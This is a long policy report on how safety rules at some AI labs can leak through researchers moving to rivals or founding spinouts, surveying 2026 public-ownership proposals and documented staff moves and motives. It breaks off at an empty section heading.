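# Researcher moves between constrained and unconstrained AI developers as a leak in safety rules

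## How can a safety rule at one AI developer leak through its staff?

A safety rule that binds only some AI developers can lose part of its effect when the people who work under it move to other developers. Suppose a government holds enough shares in one large AI company to decide what the company researches. Its representatives on the board stop a project to build models that improve their own training methods because they judge it too dangerous. Four months later, the researcher who led the project joins a competitor in which the government owns no shares, brings along two old colleagues, and restarts the work from what the three of them remember. The research then continues at the competitor, even though the first company is still obeying the board's order.

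A safety rule leaks when risky activity that it removes from the developers it binds reappears at developers it does not bind. Economists call a similar problem in climate policy carbon leakage. For example, a steel plant closes in a country that taxes emissions, and some of its output and emissions reappear in a country without the tax. A steel plant takes years to move, but a researcher can change employers in weeks, so it matters how often researchers move, why they move, and how much of their work goes with them.

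### Constrained and unconstrained developers

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains AI models at or near the best current level of capability. A constrained developer works under safety rules that slow or limit its work. An unconstrained developer is not subject to a given safety rule, though it may have strict rules of its own.

Whether a developer is "constrained" or "unconstrained" depends on the rule in question, and it can change quickly. Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* that US export controls kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide for most of June 2026. These were the first such controls the government had applied to an AI model, and they did not apply to OpenAI. Then, in the last week of June, OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's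 request.

A constraint can come from an owner, from the law, or from the developer itself, and its source largely determines its scope. An owner's rule applies only to companies in which the owner holds shares. A law can cover companies that do not exist yet, but only those within its jurisdiction and above any size threshold the legislators chose. A self-imposed rule, such as Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model, covers one company for as long as its leaders keep to it. Some rules fall between these categories. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that asks labs to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. A lab that declines breaks no law.

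How easily a rule leaks also depends on what it forbids. A ban on releasing a particular model is fairly hard to escape by changing jobs, because the trained model stays on the old employer's computers. A ban on a line of research is easier to escape, because researchers take much of what the work needs with them as knowledge.

### The ways out

The quickest route is for a researcher to take a job at a rival. The rival already has the chips, data and engineers, so the researcher can be useful there almost at once.

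Researchers can also leave to found a spinout, a new company that their former employer doesn't own. This is slower, since the founders have to raise money and rent computing power before they can train a large model. But a whole team can leave together, and the new company may start with no safety rules except the ones its founders write.

A less obvious route runs from a spinout back to a large lab. Many young companies fail. Others sell themselves or end in an acqui-hire, in which a bigger company hires the key staff, often with a licence to the technology, instead of buying the firm. If the constrained lab rehires its former researchers, their work comes under the rule again and the leak partly closes. If an unconstrained lab with far more computing power hires them, they have moved between large labs by way of the spinout, and a count of only direct moves would miss the transfer.

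### Putting a number on the leak

The size of the problem can be written as a ratio:

leakage rate = risky activity gained outside the rule ÷ risky activity removed inside it

Suppose a rule removes 10 units of risky work at a constrained lab, and 3 units appear at unconstrained labs as a result. The leakage rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3, and the rule still cuts the total by 7 units. At a rate of 1, the work moves but the total stays the same. Above 1, the rule increases the total. If 12 units appear at unconstrained labs, the rate is 1.2 and there are 2 more units of risky work than there would be without the rule. This could happen if the receiving lab has more computing power to apply to the same idea, or if one newcomer's knowledge speeds up a large team that was stuck.

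A rival's gain counts as leakage only if it happens as a result of the rule, and researchers change jobs all the time for other reasons. If the project leader had accepted the rival's offer before the halt, the rival's gain would not be leakage, and neither would anything the rival's own staff would have done anyway. If such gains account for 1 of the 3 units, the true rate is 0.2. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the halt, so an estimate has to rely on a comparison, such as departures before and after a rule, or at labs with and without one.

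There is also no agreed unit for measuring leakage. One could count researchers, computing power or months of progress, and could get very different results for the same move. A project leader is a tiny share of a lab's headcount but may hold much of its knowledge about one technique.

What leaves with a researcher is not all risk. People may also carry safety practices: the tests, release rules, monitoring and habits by which a developer limits harm from its models. If the new employer starts testing for some dangerous capability because the newcomer used to run that test, part of the risk the employer was already creating goes away. That reduction has to come off the risky activity gained outside. With 3 units gained and 2 removed in this way, the net rate is 0.1. With 4 removed it is −0.1, and the move has left the outside world slightly safer than before. An estimate that ignores this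 counts every departure as a loss, and it will be furthest off when the people leaving are the careful ones. (Their old lab may suffer for it, of course. A lab that loses the staff who ran its tests may apply its own rule badly, and then the rule removes fewer than 10 units to begin with.)

### Where public ownership would stop

In 2026 several people in the United States proposed something close to imposing safety rules on some AI labs through ownership. A public owner is a government or public fund that holds enough shares in a developer to influence its conduct. Researchers can move between developers in which it holds shares and developers in which it does not.

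The most far-reaching proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced on 18 June 2026. The bill would give a public fund half of every company it covers. The American Action Forum, a think tank, points out in *An End to AI Competition* that companies cannot meet this obligation with existing shares, so a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them to the fund. A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and place as many directors on each board as the shares allow. Those directors would not be legally liable for putting public safety ahead of the company's financial interests.

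Slowing AI down is part of the fund's stated purpose. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes the senator saying that Americans must be able to "slow it down", and describes the commission using its votes to block harmful decisions. With exactly half the votes, the commission could defeat a motion that needs a majority but could not pass one alone, so the fund could probably refuse a new project more easily than it could halt one already under way.

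The plan would cover any company whose yearly receipts from AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics exceed $200 million. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a figure the Treasury would adjust each year. This definition covers a great many companies that are not labs, including chipmakers, and Axios, in *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), lists their number among the plan's practical problems.

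The definition does not cover a new spinout, because it counts receipts from sales and not money from investors. Twenty researchers could leave a covered lab, raise several billion dollars, and spend two years on the work the commission had stopped, and they would owe the fund nothing as long as they sold little. According to the summary that accompanied the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to a new company within 90 days of its meeting the definition, so a lab could delay public ownership by delaying sales.

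The bill would close some related gaps. It adds together the receipts of companies under common control, so a covered lab could not move a forbidden project into a small subsidiary to avoid the rule. That test does not cover a spinout that the old employer does not own. The bill would also bar covered companies from forming joint ventures or sharing directors with companies below the threshold, which would remove two obvious ways for a covered lab to keep some influence over a team that had left.

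The bill has a similar gap for researchers who move abroad. Policy analysts told The Center Square, a news service, that the plan would drive AI companies offshore, and the bill includes a rule for companies that try to leave. If a foreign company takes over a covered lab's property, US tax law would generally treat that company as American if the lab's old shareholders hold more than half its stock, or if it is still run mainly from the United States and does significant business there. Because this test depends on property, shareholders and managers, a research team that resigns and joins an existing lab abroad, taking only what it knows, does not trigger it.

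Another provision affects staff, though it has had little attention from this angle. Whenever a covered company issued shares to employees, it would have to issue the same number to the fund, so rewarding a researcher with stock would dilute the other owners twice as much as it does now. A spinout under the threshold would avoid this extra dilution. The bill would therefore make it cheaper to offer equity at an uncovered company, which is a strange effect for a rule meant to slow covered companies down.

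The other provision forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct. The U.S. Senate bill does not settle whether ordering the same research halt at two rival labs would count. If a court decided that it did, the commission would have to set safety rules one lab at a time, and a researcher could escape a rule by moving from one lab to another, even if the same fund owned half of each.

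OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a much smaller stake, with every leading US lab giving 5% of its shares to a public fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware, citing a July 2026 Financial Times report, puts OpenAI's 5% at about $42.6 billion. A holding of that size would not normally let anyone stop a research project, but the rights attached to the shares may matter more than the percentage. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that U.S. Steel gave the White House a "golden share", which lets the government veto plant shutdowns and certain other decisions, but says it is unclear whether officials would seek one in AI.

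A public owner might not be strict either. Axios, in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), notes that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a vested interest when it decides whether to limit the release of one of the company's models. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge worried, in the news site NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, that officials would become less willing to impose or enforce safety rules that reduced the value of their own investment. If a public fund behaved this way, it would impose no safety constraints that could leak through staff moves.

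In early June a person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic "is not having conversations" with the administration about equity. A month later The Standard carried a similar statement from an unnamed source in *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*, and Anthropic declined to comment. Neither report says that the government asked for a stake and Anthropic refused. The Washington Examiner found in *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) that some leading firms were surprised when President Trump claimed on 5 June to be talking with the major AI companies about a partnership. Anthropic has even proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, which Sanders's summary cites in support of the bill. Still, if the government took a controlling stake in OpenAI and none in Anthropic, a government-controlled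 company and one with no government stake would want to hire many of the same people.

### What anyone has been able to observe so far

None of these plans appears to have become law or contract by December 2026. BillTrack50 (2026), a service that tracks legislation, lists one sponsor for the Sanders bill and no action since the day it was introduced and referred to the Senate Finance Committee. Roll Call, in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. The talks about a 5% stake were at an early, conceptual stage in July, and a deal might also need an act of Congress. In October the blogger Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, still described an AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation, which is weak evidence that no plan had been adopted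 by then.

The idea is not outlandish by current standards. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies. Foreign state money has reached the labs too. Bloomberg reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) that MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth, co-led an Anthropic funding round in February, though that is far from deciding what a lab may research.

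There is no record yet of how researchers at a US frontier developer behave when a public owner halts their work. The closest available evidence is departures from labs that imposed safety rules on themselves, which probably understates how many researchers would leave under a public owner. Some researchers join a cautious lab because it is cautious, and they should be slower to quit over a safety rule than people subject to a new owner's rule. A lab can also soften its own rule when valued staff threaten to leave, so the rules that survive may be the ones staff could accept. However, a fund that owned half of every large lab and could bind them all at once would tend to reduce departures, because dissatisfied researchers would have fewer places to go.

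## Who has left which frontier lab since 2020, and where did they go?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have lost more prominent researchers since 2020 than any other frontier developer. Some joined rivals, mostly Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI itself. Others founded companies, including Anthropic, which is now a frontier developer too. No public owner was involved in these moves, so they show how readily researchers change employers in ordinary times.

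### How Anthropic split from OpenAI

A group that resigned from OpenAI founded Anthropic. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years, and that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project. Amodei had helped to build GPT-3, then the most powerful language model. The group had told OpenAI that the project would probably do less product development and more research.

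Seven people from OpenAI founded the company in 2021, and its first funding round raised $124 million. The investment site inter.capital lists the founders as Amodei, his sister Daniela (OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy), Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown.

At first, Amodei told his coworkers that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence, and Sam Altman said he looked forward to years of collaboration. Amodei's later accounts are harsher. In an interview covered by The Decoder, he said that he didn't leave over technical disagreements. He had led the GPT-3 project, but other people at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases, and he no longer believed they were sincere. In June 2026, he asked why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them"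 (Business Today, 2026). According to Fortune, the whole group also left because they worried that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety.

Amodei gave these accounts while running OpenAI's closest competitor, which makes them somewhat less reliable. But the evidence from 2020 fits them fairly well. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product that year, and the people leaving said they wanted to do less product work.

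By their own account, the founders of Anthropic, the best-known spinout in AI, thought their employer was too loose about safety and wrote stricter commitments for themselves. If that is right, their move was nearly the opposite of a leak. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect most of its directors.

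But a founder's restraint binds only the founder's own company. According to Singh's *Anthropic*, the company had about 50 people and a working chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022. Amodei held it back, partly for fear that releasing it would push other labs to hurry their own releases. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November anyway.

### The new labs of 2024 to 2026

Few people tried to repeat this in the next few years because training a large model looked too expensive for a newcomer. That changed in June 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only product would be a safe AI system far more capable than people. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, notes that the company raised $1 billion within four months and reached a valuation of $32 billion less than a year later, without publishing a research plan. In August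 2024, another OpenAI co-founder, John Schulman, left OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that only three of the original 11 co-founders then remained.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Five months later, the company announced a $2 billion seed round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025).

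Many of the founders who followed chose narrower problems. TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026) partly attributes this to commercial goals at the large labs, which leave less room for exploratory research. Periodic Labs is building autonomous laboratories. Humans& works on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from the rewards. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to pursue reinforcement learning at Ineffable Intelligence. Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, founded AMI Labs because he believes current models handle text well but the physical world badly.

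| Company | Parent lab | Founders | Year | First funding | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Dario and Daniela Amodei and five others | 2021 | $124 million | Responsible development of advanced AI |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever, with Daniel Gross | 2024 | $1 billion | A safe superintelligence, and no other product |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mainly OpenAI | Mira Murati, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Lilian Weng and others | 2025 | $2 billion | General-purpose AI models |
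| Periodic Labs | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Liam Fedus, Ekin Dogus Cubuk | 2025 | $300 million | Autonomous laboratories |
| Humans& | Anthropic, xAI | Former staff of both | 2025 | $480 million | Reinforcement learning systems |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Google, Anthropic | Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini | 2025 | $35 million | AI for designing chips |
| AMI Labs | Meta | Yann LeCun | 2025 | Over $1 billion | AI that copes with the physical world |
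| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | David Silver | 2026 | $1.1 billion | AI that learns from experience |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Richard Socher, Tim Rocktäschel, Josh Tobin, Jeff Clune, Tim Shi | 2026 | $650 million | AI that improves itself |
| Discovery Loop | Google | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le, Oriol Vinyals | 2026 | Amount unclear | Automating machine learning, science and engineering |

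Some of these entries rest on better evidence than others. The amounts for Periodic Labs and Humans& come from Daily AI Bites, a small news digest. It also reports that Ricursive raised $335 million over two rounds. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Ricursive Intelligence Raises $300M in Series A Funding* (2026) covers the second round, of $300 million, which leaves $35 million for the first. The names of Periodic's founders come from Keenable's *Two founder factories* (2026), a list that software compiled from web pages. Radical Ventures also mentions Core Automation, which works on models that keep learning after initial training, but doesn't name its founders or their previous employers.

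Recursive Superintelligence is a different company from Ricursive, despite the similar name. PixelMind AI's *Recursive Superintelligence Banks $500M From GV and Nvidia at $4B Valuation* reports that it raised at least $500 million on top of a $4 billion valuation. PixelMind AI's *Richard Socher’s Recursive Superintelligence Exits Stealth With $650M* gives $650 million and a valuation of $4.65 billion. These are probably two reports of one round, because adding $650 million to the earlier $4 billion valuation gives $4.65 billion.

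The newest company in the table still has ties to Google, which its founders left. On 5 August 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the new company's website listed two more founders from Google, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Dean and Vinyals had been technical co-leads of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Alphabet, Google's parent company, joined the first funding round, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), which made Google a part-owner of its four former employees' company.

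Two of these aims come close to building models that improve their own training methods, the work that the imaginary board in this report's opening halted. Recursive Superintelligence exists to do this, and Dean, in a thread that Jacobs reproduced, put automating machine learning first among Discovery Loop's goals. A researcher whose lab had banned such work in the autumn of 2026 could have applied to either company. Funding would not have been much of an obstacle to starting a third such company, since Ineffable's first round was almost nine times the size of Anthropic's.

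Radical Ventures counts more than 40 such new labs, which have together raised $40 billion, and more than 40 founders from DeepMind alone. The firm has invested in many of these companies and has an interest in describing a boom. Its count also includes founders who came straight from universities, so it overstates how many companies grew out of frontier labs.

### Moves between existing labs

Meta spent the summer of 2025 hiring for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to OODA Loop, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often personally made offers to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes reported pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and some in the billions. Meta also hired from the new labs: Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence,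 and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, joined Meta late in the year.

The number of researchers Meta took from OpenAI is harder to establish. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025*, another list compiled by software, names twelve. Three of them, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, had worked together in OpenAI's Zurich office, and the list cites Reuters for their move. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* notes that several of Meta's recruits quickly left, some of them for OpenAI.

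On 14 January 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz were returning to OpenAI from Thinking Machines. Murati reportedly told her staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", but Simo wrote that he had already told Murati he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. Kahn and Goldman report that two more researchers were leaving the next day. Lia Guy was going to OpenAI, and they do not say where Ian O'Connell was going.

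In July 2026 Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. She said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused role. Within days she was on her way back to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop better ones, according to a report in The Information that Axios relayed. By then Zoph had left OpenAI for a second time, a departure that Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* called unexplained.

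Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026. He was a co-lead of Gemini and a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Less than two years earlier, Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his team back from his start-up, Character.ai. Within days of Shazeer's departure, John Jumper announced that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and two colleagues from that project, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. Jumper reportedly has to serve a year of garden leave first, during which Google pays him but he cannot work, so he may not start at Anthropic until many months after his announcement.

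Safety staff change employers as well. TechBriefly (2026) reported that Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff in July that he was leaving. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* does not give his destination.

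Two Anthropic employees moved to OpenAI in the autumn, and both moves were well publicized. Cat Wu, who had managed Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, left on 30 October. Within a week, OpenAI confirmed that it had hired her to lead product management for its core products, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code前负责人Cat Wu宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026). Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the same tool, announced his departure on 24 October and his new job at OpenAI on 26 November, according to 新浪网's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026). Neither was a researcher in the narrow sense. Both left before Anthropic announced its November training delay, so that announcement cannot have prompted their departures.

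### What the counts miss

No one keeps a complete record of these moves. The closest is an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere, possibly to start-ups, universities or banks.

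Zeki used public information and may have missed people without public profiles. It also left out managers and executives, so its figures may omit some of the most senior people.

Its comparison of labs also depends heavily on how fast each lab is growing. For every person who left, Anthropic hired 22 in 2025, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3, while DeepMind's figure had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. These ratios don't show that people at DeepMind are eleven times as likely to quit as people at Anthropic. Two labs that each lose a tenth of their researchers in a year can have very different ratios. One with 100 researchers that hires 160 has a ratio of 16 to 1, while one with 1,000 that hires 200 has a ratio of 2 to 1. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%, so hiring alone could explain a large part of the gap.

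Figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire have a similar weakness. In 2025 it found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic, Fortune (2025) reported. SignalFire said some of this was to be expected, since Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

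TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports SignalFire's figures for the share of staff hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later: 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Between a fifth and a little over a third of new staff, across all roles and not only research, therefore left within two years, although no public fund had taken over any of these companies. If a public fund took over a lab and 15% of its recent hires left in the following year, that alone would not show that the fund had driven anyone out.

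Lists of named researchers are the weakest evidence, because they include only people someone thought worth reporting. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the main AlphaFold paper have since left DeepMind, but the headlines of June 2026 were about three people from that project.

Counts of researcher moves can differ a lot, even between two lists that Keenable's software produced two days apart. Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026) lists 21 moves between January 2025 and August 2026, with OpenAI to Meta as the busiest route at seven people. Keenable's *Thinking Machines supplied the largest researcher corridor* (2026) lists 25 moves over the same months, with only two people going from OpenAI to Meta and six on the busiest route, from Thinking Machines to OpenAI. Part of the difference is that the longer list also counts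 people who left to found companies. But for nearly the same question and period, Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* (2026) lists 14 moves and Keenable's *The AI talent war* (2026) lists 46.

Such lists are useful for finding leads but little else. Reporting by Fortune and Axios supports seven of the 21 moves on the shorter list: Shazeer, Jumper, Adler, Pritzel, Zoph, Metz and Weng. Most of the rest may well be right, but the software makes mistakes. Its family tree of AI companies shows eight Anthropic co-founders who left OpenAI, while Anthropic's own filing gives seven co-founders in total.

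### Toward stricter rules or looser ones?

Whether these moves resemble leakage depends on the rules at the old and new employers. One workable test is whether each developer had, at the time of the move, published a document saying it would add certain safeguards or hold a model back if the model could do some dangerous thing. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. A move counts as toward stricter rules if only the new employer had such a document, and toward looser rules if only the old one did. If both or neither had one, the direction is unclear.

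The test is crude because it ignores how strict each document is and whether the company obeys it. Ranking the large labs would require judging wording that the companies keep revising, and reputation is a poor substitute. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

News reports, or statements from the people and companies involved, support 14 of the moves between labs described above that have a known destination. The table sorts these moves and the ten foundings. None of the nine younger companies appears to have published such a document by the time it launched, or before the people listed here left it, and the table is sorted on that assumption.

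| Direction | Moves between labs | Foundings |
|---|---|---|
| Toward stricter published rules | 7: Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz, Guy and Weng to OpenAI; Tulloch and Gross to Meta | None |
| Toward looser published rules | None | 9: every company in the earlier table except Anthropic |
| Unclear | 7: Shazeer, Wu and Shihipar to OpenAI; Jumper, Adler, Pritzel and Vallone to Anthropic | 1: Anthropic |

This sorting is a weaker guide to danger than it might seem. Weng's move counts as one toward stricter rules, yet she reportedly went to work on self-improving AI at a company with far more computing power than the one she left. Ricursive's founding counts as a move toward looser rules, but the company makes chip-design tools and may never train a model that such rules would restrict. Anthropic's founding is classed as unclear only because nobody had yet published a document of this kind in 2021.

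A public owner's rules would instead cover only the companies it controlled. If it had controlled only OpenAI throughout this period, eight of the 14 moves would have brought people under its rules, and one, Vallone's, would have taken someone out. If it had controlled only Google DeepMind, four people would have left and none would have entered. But if all 12 researchers whom Keenable's software lists as leaving OpenAI for Meta did so, the OpenAI count would become eight in and 13 out, not including anyone who left to found a company.

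## Do safety rules, pay or mission drive researchers out?

A safety rule causes a leak only if it drives researchers away, and a list of moves doesn't show why people moved. Most of the public evidence since 2020 is against the usual worry that strict rules push researchers toward looser labs. Many researchers have resigned because they thought their employer was too careless, while only two prominent ones, both from Google, seem to have come close to saying they left because it was too careful. But people who dislike safety rules have good reasons to keep quiet about it, and money probably explains more departures than either complaint does.

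### Money, computing power and freedom

An executive recruiter told Axios that researchers move partly for money and partly out of "some ego about changing the world". Some want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before the company goes public. Others expect AI to automate much of their work and want to earn what they can while their skills are still scarce.

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) put the average employee's wealth at more than $40 million, and that of at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more. The typical employee has less than the average, since those 400 people would own at least $40 billion between them. These fortunes change quickly. Nolan reports that Anthropic's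 value slipped from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading toward $1 trillion nine days later.

An employee's shares in a lab vest, or become the employee's own, only after a set period of work. At Anthropic the wait is six months, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left in September 2026. Someone who dislikes a new rule therefore has a reason to stay until the next vesting date, so a rule may cause departures months later.

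Top researchers also say they care about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A halt affects all three. The project leader in this report's opening example loses her project, the chips reserved for it, and much of her say over what comes next, while her salary stays the same. If she then says she is leaving for the freedom to pursue her own ideas, she is leaving because of the rule, even if she never mentions safety.

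The effect of mission is less clear. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as understanding the dangers of AI but racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Anyone who believes this has a reason to accept strict rules at the leading lab, but also a reason to oppose rules that bind only that lab, because a careless rival could then take the lead. If a public owner controlled one lab and none of its competitors, some of the most safety-minded staff might oppose a halt. I doubt many would join the careless rival in protest, but some might found a lab with their own rules, as Anthropic's founders did.

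### Leaving because the rules were too weak

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he led the Superalignment team. The team studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Leike wrote that safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. *When the Safety Team Leaves*, a blog post by ekkos and a fairly weak source, also lists Ilya Sutskever and the safety researcher Steven Adler among that year's departures. It repeats an estimate that about half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left by mid-2024. Adler later co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

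Coxon's resignation drew far more attention. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). After four months at Anthropic, he left the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post viewed more than 115 million times.

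His account is more believable because leaving cost him money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to start cutting corners.

Coxon's two moves are poor examples of the usual worry that researchers will leave constrained developers for less constrained ones. He first moved to a lab he thought was stricter and then left the industry, so his second move gave no rival his knowledge of pretraining.

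Most people who share Coxon's fears have stayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that employees are more concerned the more senior they are. Coxon thinks such people stay out of a kind of fatalism, because they assume the race will go on without them and so try to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

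There is some evidence of wider support for tighter rules. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. They are a minority, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone employ roughly 9,000 people. The tools could also slow every lab, and an employee can want that while resenting a rule that slows only their own.

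David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October 2026. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company had "thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer worked as AI grew more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, whose layers of backup stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

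Other cases are less clear. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say exactly why he was leaving, though he wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. A former employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told The Verge (*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*) that many people there were disillusioned by its disregard for safety. The same person also complained that xAI was stuck catching up with its rivals, which is a reason to leave regardless of how a company handles safety.

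On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research underlies today's AI models, asked safety-minded employees to leave. His open letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), argues that safety work inside the labs isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He accepts that insiders have a real reason to stay, because they have far more information and resources than the public. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he runs that is trying to build safe AI. He wrote that it lacked "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

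People who took his advice would be leaving for a non-profit, not a lab with looser safety rules, so their moves would not be a leak in the usual sense. But if many did, the labs would lose the staff most likely to object to a dangerous project. Coxon and Robinson had both resigned before the letter appeared, so their resignations don't show whether the letter worked.

### Leaving because the rules were too strict

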